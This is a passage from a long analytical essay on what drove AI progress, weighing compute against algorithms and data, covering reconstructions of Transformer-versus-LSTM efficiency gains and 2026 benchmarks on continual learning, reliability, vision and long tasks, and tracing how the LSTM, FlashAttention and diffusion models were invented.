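The adjusted formula assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this rules out one company being ahead of another, and shows that the formula's estimate could be too high or too low as a result.

If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons. The formula includes only the data, so it overestimates the effect of data and underestimates progress in algorithms. The errors reverse if developers with better algorithms use less data because they are already ahead. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden algorithmic quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 produced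 an estimate of 93%.

The published estimate may be too high. The exponent on data in the Chinchilla formula is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill's first guess is that the rate is about nine times too high.

That correction is probably too large. Applying a rate nine times lower to the whole estimate would reduce it from 22,000-fold to about threefold, which is less than experiments find for the Transformer even on tiny networks. Whitfill also says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

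### Rebuilding the old networks

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose both the algorithm and the compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by rebuilding old methods and measuring them.

They began with ablations, which are experiments that remove or revert one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. Starting from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much extra compute each older version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the newer parts helped only a little:

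- A newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) gained 1.17-fold.
- A newer way of encoding the order of tokens gained 1.44-fold.
- Different schedules for the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change, differed by less than 5%.
- Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gained 1.87-fold.
- A modern optimiser gained 1.67-fold over a well-tuned older one.

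The gains also overlap. Reverting four parts together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicts 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading architecture for language before the Transformer. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7. They explain that parts are designed to work together. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates each part's contribution. Multiplying the gains reported in individual papers therefore gives too large a total.

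These small-scale tests explained less than 10-fold of the supposed 22,000-fold total. Allowing for methods the team did not test raised that to less than 100-fold.

To see how the gains change with scale, the team then trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million on web text, and fitted the law L = E + K/Cˢ to each. The slope s was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. It was 0.089 for a Transformer without four later improvements, so nearly all of the change in slope came with the Transformer itself. With these slopes, a modern Transformer given ten times the compute matches an LSTM given about 24 times the compute. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, and about 200-fold over six such increases. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

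The other scale-dependent change was the move to Chinchilla's balance between network size and training text. The 2020 rule it replaced does about as well at around 10¹⁹ FLOP but falls behind at larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the loss formula instead of measuring it, and got about 3.4-fold at 10²² FLOP and 7.3-fold at 10²³. These figures are approximate because the calculation uses the published Chinchilla constants, not the refitted ones.

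At the compute of leading 2023 models (about 10²² FLOP on the trend the team uses), the reconstructed gain is 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributes a factor of 352, rebalancing a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. The first two changes depend on scale and together account for 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5.

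These figures come from the latest version of the study. Commentators usually quote the first version, from November 2025, which gave different numbers:

| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer compared with LSTM, small scale | 6.28-fold | 7.9-fold |
| Prediction from multiplying separate gains | 16.7-fold | 21.7-fold |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930-fold | 3,360-fold |
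| Share from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already drawn a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They used the published compute figures for the first Transformers and rival machine translation models to estimate the Transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold. In their own tests on small language models, the improvements they classed as independent of compute produced a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Those they classed as dependent on compute made small models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew. Sanderson and colleagues emphasize the first group because those gains would remain available even if nobody could get more chips.

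### One invention that looks like many

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, one old invention can look like years of new progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) supposes that the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Suppose also that after 2018 nobody improves the algorithm and developers only train bigger Transformers. A study that uses the LSTM as its baseline would still find an extra tenfold algorithmic gain by 2025, or about 39% a year for seven years.

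The same study would find no progress if its baseline were the 2018 Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate how much difference growing compute budgets made. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold for frontier models but only 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain still came from the Transformer.

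Byrnes divides what people call algorithmic progress into five parts. The first is improvements to the core learning algorithm, which, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. The second is methods that let models handle long texts, which are important but hard to quantify. The third is engineers' continuing work to fit software to new chips, where gains are limited because a chip can't exceed 100% utilization. The fourth is better data. The fifth is changes that gave models new uses, such as training on human feedback, which an efficiency figure doesn't capture.

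Byrnes checks this breakdown on nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the reduction might be sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better-fitted software and eightfold from better data. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, but it shows how several moderate gains can multiply into a large one.

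Byrnes also doubts a higher figure from Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. For example, if a company buys more chips, the larger cluster may be harder to keep busy, so the share of its capacity in use drops from 60% to 40%. If engineers then get it back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although an outsider would see only that its compute had grown.

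### Extrapolation and missing methods

The 3,360-fold total depends on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the total applies. In a February 2026 review of the evidence for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, called this "heroically extrapolating". Over that distance, small errors in the slopes greatly change the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

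That range includes 22,000, so the reconstruction doesn't prove that the older estimate was too high. It gives stronger evidence about where the gains came from, since the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total across the whole range. However, researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap.

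The reconstruction may also understate scale dependence, because it gives mixture-of-experts networks the same twofold gain at every scale. Such a network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a scaling law to these networks and predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP. In a test of that prediction, a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token slightly outperformed a conventional model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens.

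Forethought cites another study's estimate of a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues reply that the newer designs fall outside the period they studied, so the higher figures may be better evidence about progress since 2023 than about the 22,000 figure.

A larger omission is post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho estimates that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some maths and science tests. Nobody has a good estimate of how fast such gains accumulate, because developers publish little about the compute they use. Forethought expects these gains to depend strongly on scale, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, but it finds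 no conclusive evidence.

### Better data

Some of the measured gain may come from better data rather than better learning algorithms. Ho's review credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that data accounts for most of it. Developers used to train models on largely uncurated web pages, but they now use heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay a lot for this data. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

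Gains that seem to come from better data can also come from compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Studies of progress usually count only the small model's compute, so part of the improvement they attribute to better software comes from compute already used on the larger model.

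In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim about data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on many combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave a gain of about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year). Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, so these gains overlap too.

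The result supports Millidge's view, with two reservations. The recipes start with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the experiment leaves out the most valuable change in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. It also used small models, which benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste. Forethought cites a paper finding that filtering helps less as compute grows, until using all the data works best. If that is right, filtering loses value with scale while the Transformer gains it, so an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would make data look more important relative to architecture than it is at larger scales.

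### Ho's estimate of tenfold a year

Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that better algorithms and data, including post-training, together cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. He based this partly on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and compared models' scores with their training compute. They estimated a reduction of about sixfold a year, but the result ranged from no progress to 50-fold depending on which family of models they used to estimate how much capability rises with compute. They also assumed that the gains do not depend on scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

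Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If software efficiency has improved tenfold a year, software would account for about 59% of progress on a logarithmic scale and compute for 41%. The tenfold estimate has a wide interval, so this split could easily be wrong. If software efficiency has improved twofold a year, compute would account for 70%.

Ho finds the tenfold yearly figure hard to explain, because it implies a million-fold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs. He thinks better data and scale dependence both contribute, but isn't sure they account for all of it. He also notes that capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Scaling up an old invention cannot explain that improvement, but better data might.

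### Chips without ideas, and ideas without chips

These findings support the weaker form of premise 1, that compute has mattered a great deal, but not the claim that human ingenuity is irrelevant, because compute multiplied the value of a few ideas. A Shapley value of 81% for compute averages its contribution over many hypothetical orders of events, so it does not mean that compute alone would have delivered 81% of the progress.

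Without those ideas, a developer still using LSTMs and the older methods in 2023 would have needed 3,360 times as much compute to match the leading models, if the latest reconstruction is roughly right. With compute budgets growing fivefold a year, that is a delay of about five years, and it would have lengthened as the Transformer's advantage grew. An LSTM might not even have been able to use that much compute, because it has to process tokens in sequence. A Transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which makes it much easier to spread the work over many chips. Patel and Han argue that the main contribution of research on models was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all.

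New algorithms would have achieved little without the compute, either. A millionth of the 2023 compute budget is about 10¹⁶ FLOP, within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. At that scale, the modern Transformer was only about ten times as efficient as the LSTM.

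## Is more compute closing the gaps that remain?

mesaoptimizer's comment names no missing piece, but other people have named plenty. Five come up most often. Models stop learning once training ends, they need far more examples than people do, they make mistakes on easy questions, they misread images, and they lose their way in long pieces of work. These are gaps in ability, and closing one might take a new algorithm or only a larger run of an existing one. Models improved on all five during 2026, sometimes very quickly. It is much harder to establish how much of that came from compute.

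### Learning after training

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so whatever it learns on the job has to fit in its context, the text it can read while it works, which can include its own notes. A new employee, by contrast, keeps improving for months. A system would close this gap if it could start an unfamiliar job badly, get better through months of practice, and keep its older skills.

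EBR-bench is a small version of that test, based on an obscure card-based board game called Earthborne Rangers. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), a model plays the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times. It gets the rulebook, a card database and encouragement to take notes. Its goal is to score well in the last fifth of the playthroughs. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours, and an expert achieves 20 of the 21 objectives.

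In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs of a game in which the most important decision is choosing a deck of cards. The models had plenty of practice runs to try different decks but kept returning to a few. A strategy guide from an experienced player gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch AI took this as a sign that extra run-time compute does not overcome every weakness.

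Newer models soon did better. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI now bans, according to an October update listed on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Ou then found in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over 10 playthroughs.

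ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* supports the same conclusion. It measured how much successive models improved in two hours on 18 tasks, chosen so that the models started at a similar level. The speed of learning nearly doubled every three months between the models of September 2025 and those of May 2026.

Both tests are short. Ten playthroughs would take a person 20 to 40 hours, which is more like a first week in a job than a first year. The models also learned from their context, without any change to their parameters. GPT-3 showed the first signs of this substitute for true continual learning. It now works nearly as well as human practice for one board game, but a year of notes would be much harder to manage than a week of them.

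### Learning from few examples

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets a demanding standard for this gap. ARC Prize, a foundation that grew out of a test by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, and guess the goal. People can solve all the games.

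In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and on 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person. It did this by writing the rules of each game as compact logical statements and inventing its own shorthand to track the game's state.

The score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Another harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. At the same reasoning setting, the second harness raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut the cost from about $41,000 to $19,000. Both harnesses ran the same model, so none of the difference came from training compute.

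ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a model learns after it has been trained, but the training itself still takes an enormous amount of data. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, limits training text to 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has encountered. Chinchilla trained on about 10,000 times as much. A system would close this part of the gap if it reached adult competence with only as much experience as a child gets. It's debatable whether AGI needs to do this. If developers train a model once and it then learns new skills quickly, needing so much data makes it more expensive to build but doesn't mean it lacks an ability. That need would still matter in fields where little data exists.

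### Reliability on easy questions

The newest measurement of reliability comes from a Google paper, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which uses questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The team kept an original question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three out of four people solved it without tools. They then wrote variants that change names or layout but keep the same logic. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

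Eighteen models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. The strict score is the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a family, are all right. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, drawn at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. With five correct answers out of six, that is 5/15, or one third, so a single slip costs a lot. The score for a family multiplies the four questions' chances together.

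The best five models scored 96% to 98% on the usual measure but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Its strict score would have been only about 70% (0.978 to the power 16) if its errors had fallen at random, but they cluster on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it only sometimes got wrong.

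The standard for closing this gap should be whether a system makes fewer mistakes on routine work than a careful person who has time to check. Requiring perfection would be unfair, because people make mistakes too. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. If people did equally well on the variants and their errors were independent, they would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time, with one try at each. Kelly and colleagues gave people one try at each question, so their test does not settle whether systems meet the standard.

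Extra reasoning helps. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its strict score from 63.1% to 80.5%.

### Visual perception

Almost none of Carbon's gain came from questions about images. More reasoning raised its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Models repeatedly struggled with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring.

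People find these questions easy. On the candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on maths and algorithms (76%), while models did best on maths and algorithms and worst on vision. To close the gap, a model would have to read an ordinary picture at least as accurately as a person who looks at it for a minute. GPT-6.2 Astra may be close, with a strict score of 90.2% on vision. The next best model scored 81.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2, which is stronger on many professional tasks, scored 62.4%.

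### Long independent work

The economic definition of AGI depends most on this gap. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Trained evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

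In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model succeeded on 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

A second freelancer's work would sometimes fall short of the first's, so parity with people is somewhere below 100%. But the index leaves out some of what makes a job difficult, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to other people or waiting to see results. Every project also counts equally, so an agent can raise its score by mastering the shorter ones.

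Other tests also show fast progress with a gap remaining. In MirrorCode, a model can work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best score in July was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

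### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record at release. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year from 2023 to early 2025. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year.

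Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The trend predicted about 168 for that date, so the model reached its score about five months early. The score is at the top of the trend's 90% prediction interval, and Bogaart and colleagues call it just one data point. A model's score can also change between reports. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while the November figure was 169.

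An average can rise while a particular gap stays open. Lee's breakdown put GPT-6 Astra at 170 for maths but 164 for software engineering. The two best-known models Hong tested lead the index but did not meet an employer's standard. The index is more useful for studying the effect of compute, because it covers many models on one scale.

### How much of the gain came from compute?

A few pairs of models in the index come close to a controlled test of reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek-R1, which adds reasoning training to the same base model, scored 139.7. That 6.6-point gain is more than models without reasoning training gained in a year, and reinforcement learning still took very little compute compared with pretraining at the time. But R1 also uses more compute to answer each question, so part of the gain comes from compute at run time. The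 effect was smaller for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which differs from its "Thinking" version by only about one point.

The biggest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Grok 4, still the model with the largest known training run, scored 146.9 in July 2025, slightly below the 147.5 that OpenAI's o3-pro had scored a month earlier.

Small new models also outperform large old ones. Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, scored 129.0 and uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, scored 145.0 and uses about 3 billion per token. To match Llama's pretraining compute, Qwen would have had to be trained on about 135 times as much text as Llama. That is about 2,000 trillion tokens, many times more than any developer is known to have used. Better methods and data must explain most of the difference, although distillation from larger models may have helped.

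Ho remarked for Epoch AI that frontier models had progressed for a year without much growth in training compute. This is the best evidence at the frontier against the simple view that more compute drives progress. The index confirms that models improved, with the record rising from 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 to 156.2 for GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, or about 12 points a year.

Some developers give a different explanation. Google DeepMind credited more compute and organisational investment for Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "years of research and big bets" across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could mean any mix of ideas and compute.

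These accounts are compatible because training runs are only one use of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company can use new chips to test more ideas, generate more data and let models reason for longer, even if its largest training run stays the same size. Ho's remark therefore weakens the claim that bigger training runs drive progress. It does much less to weaken the claim that experiments drive progress, which premise 4 depends on.

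The most recent gains are the hardest to divide up. Claude Fable 5.2 improved greatly on the version before it:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| Humanity's First Exam, strict score | 49.7% | 73.7% |
| Humanity's First Exam, vision questions only | 30.5% | 62.4% |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 73.4% |

Anthropic also cut the price by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A much larger network would normally cost more to run, so the lower price is weak evidence that size was not the main cause of the improvement. But Anthropic could have accepted a lower margin, and it could have used more compute by training a network of the same size for longer. Without knowing the training compute of both versions, nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the improvement came from more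 compute.

### Sceptics of scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field is returning to an "age of research". He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He argued that the field now has big computers, the supply of pretraining text is running down, and a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform what models can do. His main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. A model can excel at competitive programming yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

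Hong's result fits this diagnosis, because the models that top the index still disappointed an employer. The results on ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench count against the diagnosis, since both use games that models should not know well. This evidence is weaker if developers trained on similar games. Epoch AI noted in July that focused training could plausibly improve EBR-bench scores.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years and now runs his own company, thinks that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI. In his view, text leaves out most of what a small child knows about how objects behave. He wants systems that learn a model of the physical world from video and other sensory data and plan by predicting the effects of their actions.

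LeCun has made this case with unusually testable examples. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an object on a table moves when you push the table, that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, models could correctly say what happens to the object. The interview was on the internet as text by then, so a correct answer to that one example proves little, but later models have handled many variations on it.

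In 2023 LeCun argued that the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being correct. He thought that only a major redesign could fix this. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Neon wrote an average of 9,852 tokens of reasoning and got 96.8% of answers right. The formula gives that result only if e is about one in 300,000. It is more plausible that the model does recover, because models trained to reason can notice and correct their mistakes. Longer reasoning usually improved answers on that test.

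Chollet, who published the first ARC test in 2019, argued that large language models mostly apply memorised patterns, so they fail on puzzles that require a new solution on the spot. For years the scores supported this. By ARC Prize's account, they rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, despite a huge increase in scale. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough. GPT-6 Astra has since nearly completed the third version of the test.

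The newest models' progress on EBR-bench is the kind of learning from their own experience that Sutton calls for. But it adds little to what they had already learned from human text and from training that ended before their release.

### Optimists and the middle position

In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expressed the optimists' view as a rule that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The rule implies that each further step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the last, and that adding resources keeps producing gains. Dario Amodei of Anthropic holds the "big blob of compute" view and is relaxed about the remaining gaps. He told Patel in 2026 that continual learning may not be a barrier, since pretraining, reinforcement learning and a long context might together provide enough of the same benefit.

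Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, takes a middle position. In December 2025 he said that developers must push scaling to the maximum, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. But he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary, and described DeepMind's effort as about half scaling and half innovation. Many of the missing pieces he lists are also on the list above, including continual learning, long-term planning and consistency.

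Optimistic predictions also have a mixed record. In January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. That October, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed 97.5% of projects. Given the scores a year later, the prediction looks premature but not foolish.

The simplest optimistic view, that ever larger pretraining runs would be enough, held up less well. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and it scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, higher than every earlier model without reasoning training. But o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier, scored 141.5.

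### The same methods, or new ones?

Sceptics and optimists can both cite the record in their favour because "scaling" has two meanings. It can mean more compute with today's methods, or more compute plus any new methods invented along the way. Sceptics usually predict that the first will fail. When a model later passes their test, optimists count it as a win for scaling, although the model often used a method invented after the prediction.

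On ARC, four years of larger pretraining runs raised scores by about 5 percentage points, while reasoning training and long chains of thought added about 70 more within months. Chollet's objection was right about the method that existed when he made it, though he was wrong if he expected the next one to take long. The optimists were right that language models would reach high scores, but enlarging GPT-4o alone would probably not have achieved this yet.

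Compute remains important with the new methods, because reinforcement learning still depends on pretraining and long reasoning uses extra compute at run time. The reasoning method gave developers a new use for their chips, as the Transformer had.

A proper test of the strong scaling hypothesis would increase compute, perhaps a hundredfold, while holding the methods and data recipe fixed. No developer has much reason to pay for that, since adding the latest improvements to an expensive run costs little and makes the model better. GPT-4.5 is probably the closest public example, and it was a good model but not a transformative one.

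The evidence on premise 2 therefore fits awkwardly with mesaoptimizer's argument. Something was missing in 2024, and researchers soon found part of it. But the additions that helped most were rewarding a model for correct answers, letting it write out its reasoning, and saving that reasoning between steps. These methods are easy to describe, and none is alien. Training may have built something much stranger inside the networks as a result, which would fit the growth reading of premise 4 better than the claim that people could not have thought of the methods.

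## How were the ingredients of today's systems found?

Premise 3 holds that researchers would not come upon the missing pieces by thought alone. One way to test it is to look at how they came upon earlier pieces. The papers that introduced those pieces usually explain what the inventors knew, what they tried and whether they understood the result. (Authors also tidy up their stories, so a lucky find can look like a deduction in print.)

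A researcher can think of a method at a desk and still need an experiment, cheap or expensive, to find out whether it is worth using. Premise 3 is most plausible if people could not even have thought of the method.

### From a diagnosis to a design

The inventors of the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor in language models, arrived at it largely by reasoning. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in its internal values. Early recurrent networks had great difficulty learning connections between items far apart. Sepp Hochreiter worked out why in a 1991 thesis, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, used that explanation to design the LSTM.

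To train a recurrent network, the training program sends an error signal backwards through the sequence. Each step back multiplies the signal by

f′ × w

where w is the weight of a connection and f′ is the slope of the unit's activation function. If these factors stay above 1, the signal explodes, and if they stay below 1, it vanishes. The slope of the usual activation function was never more than 0.25. With a weight of 2, each factor is therefore at most 0.5, and after 20 steps less than a millionth of the signal remains. Larger weights do not help, because they push the unit into the flat part of its curve, where the slope shrinks faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate does not help either, because it amplifies recent and distant signals equally.

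A solution follows from the same formula, because the signal stays constant if f′ × w equals 1. A unit can achieve this by passing its value unchanged to itself through a connection with a weight of 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called this a "constant error carrousel". It worked on its own only for simple problems, and they could explain why. The same incoming weight had to store useful inputs and ignore others, and the same outgoing weight had to release the memory at some times and hold it back at others. They therefore added gates, which are units that learn when to let information in and out.

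In experiments on artificial sequences, the LSTM learned connections across more than 1,000 steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also found that guessing weights at random solved many of the test problems in earlier papers faster than the methods those papers proposed. Those problems were too easy, which is always a risk with small experiments.

FlashAttention, a faster way to run Transformers, also began with a diagnosis, this time of the hardware. A Transformer's attention step scores how relevant each token is to every other token, so a passage of N tokens needs a table of N² scores. By 2022 many teams had tried to save arithmetic by approximating the table, but their methods often saved no time. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) argued that those teams had overlooked the time a chip takes to move numbers in and out of memory. Nvidia's A100 chip has a large main memory and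 a tiny on-chip memory that is about ten times as fast. Standard programs wrote the whole table to the slower main memory and then read it back.

Dao and colleagues combined two established techniques. They split the table into blocks that fit in the fast memory, keeping running totals so that the blocks add up to exactly the right answer. They also recalculated the scores when training needed them again, instead of storing them. This takes more arithmetic but much less time, as their measurements on a medium-sized GPT-2 show:

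| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Traffic to slow memory (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

They also proved that the traffic grows as N²d²/M, where d is the length of the vectors that attention compares and M is the size of the fast memory. The standard method's traffic grows as N² + Nd. The saving is large because d² is usually many times smaller than M. They proved that no exact method can improve on FlashAttention's growth rate for every size of fast memory. The output is mathematically the same as the standard method's, so nobody had to train a large model to find out whether quality would suffer. According to *GatedFWA* (2025), FlashAttention is the default in modern language-model software.

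### Theories that experiments corrected

Diffusion models, a major family of image generators, began with an idea borrowed from the statistical physics of systems that are not in equilibrium. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, wanted a model flexible enough to describe complicated data but simple enough to calculate with. In their method, noise destroys an image over many small steps, and a network learns to reverse each step. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and works backwards.

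A mathematical result from 1949 made this practical. If the steps are small enough, each reversed step has the same form as the forward one, so the network only has to estimate an average and a spread. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tried the method on a two-dimensional spiral, handwritten digits, small photographs and a few other simple data sets.

Five years later, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) still knew of no demonstration that diffusion could produce high-quality images. They provided one in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, partly by using theory. They had the network predict the noise in an image, and showed that this made diffusion equivalent to another known method. But the change improved image quality only after they departed from the theory.

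The theory supplies a training objective that weights each noise level differently. Ho, Jain and Abbeel compared versions by FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). With the theoretical weights, predicting the noise scored 13.51, slightly worse than the 13.22 of the older approach. When they dropped the weights, the score improved to 3.17. The unweighted version was slightly worse by the theory's own measure, how compactly the model can encode an image.

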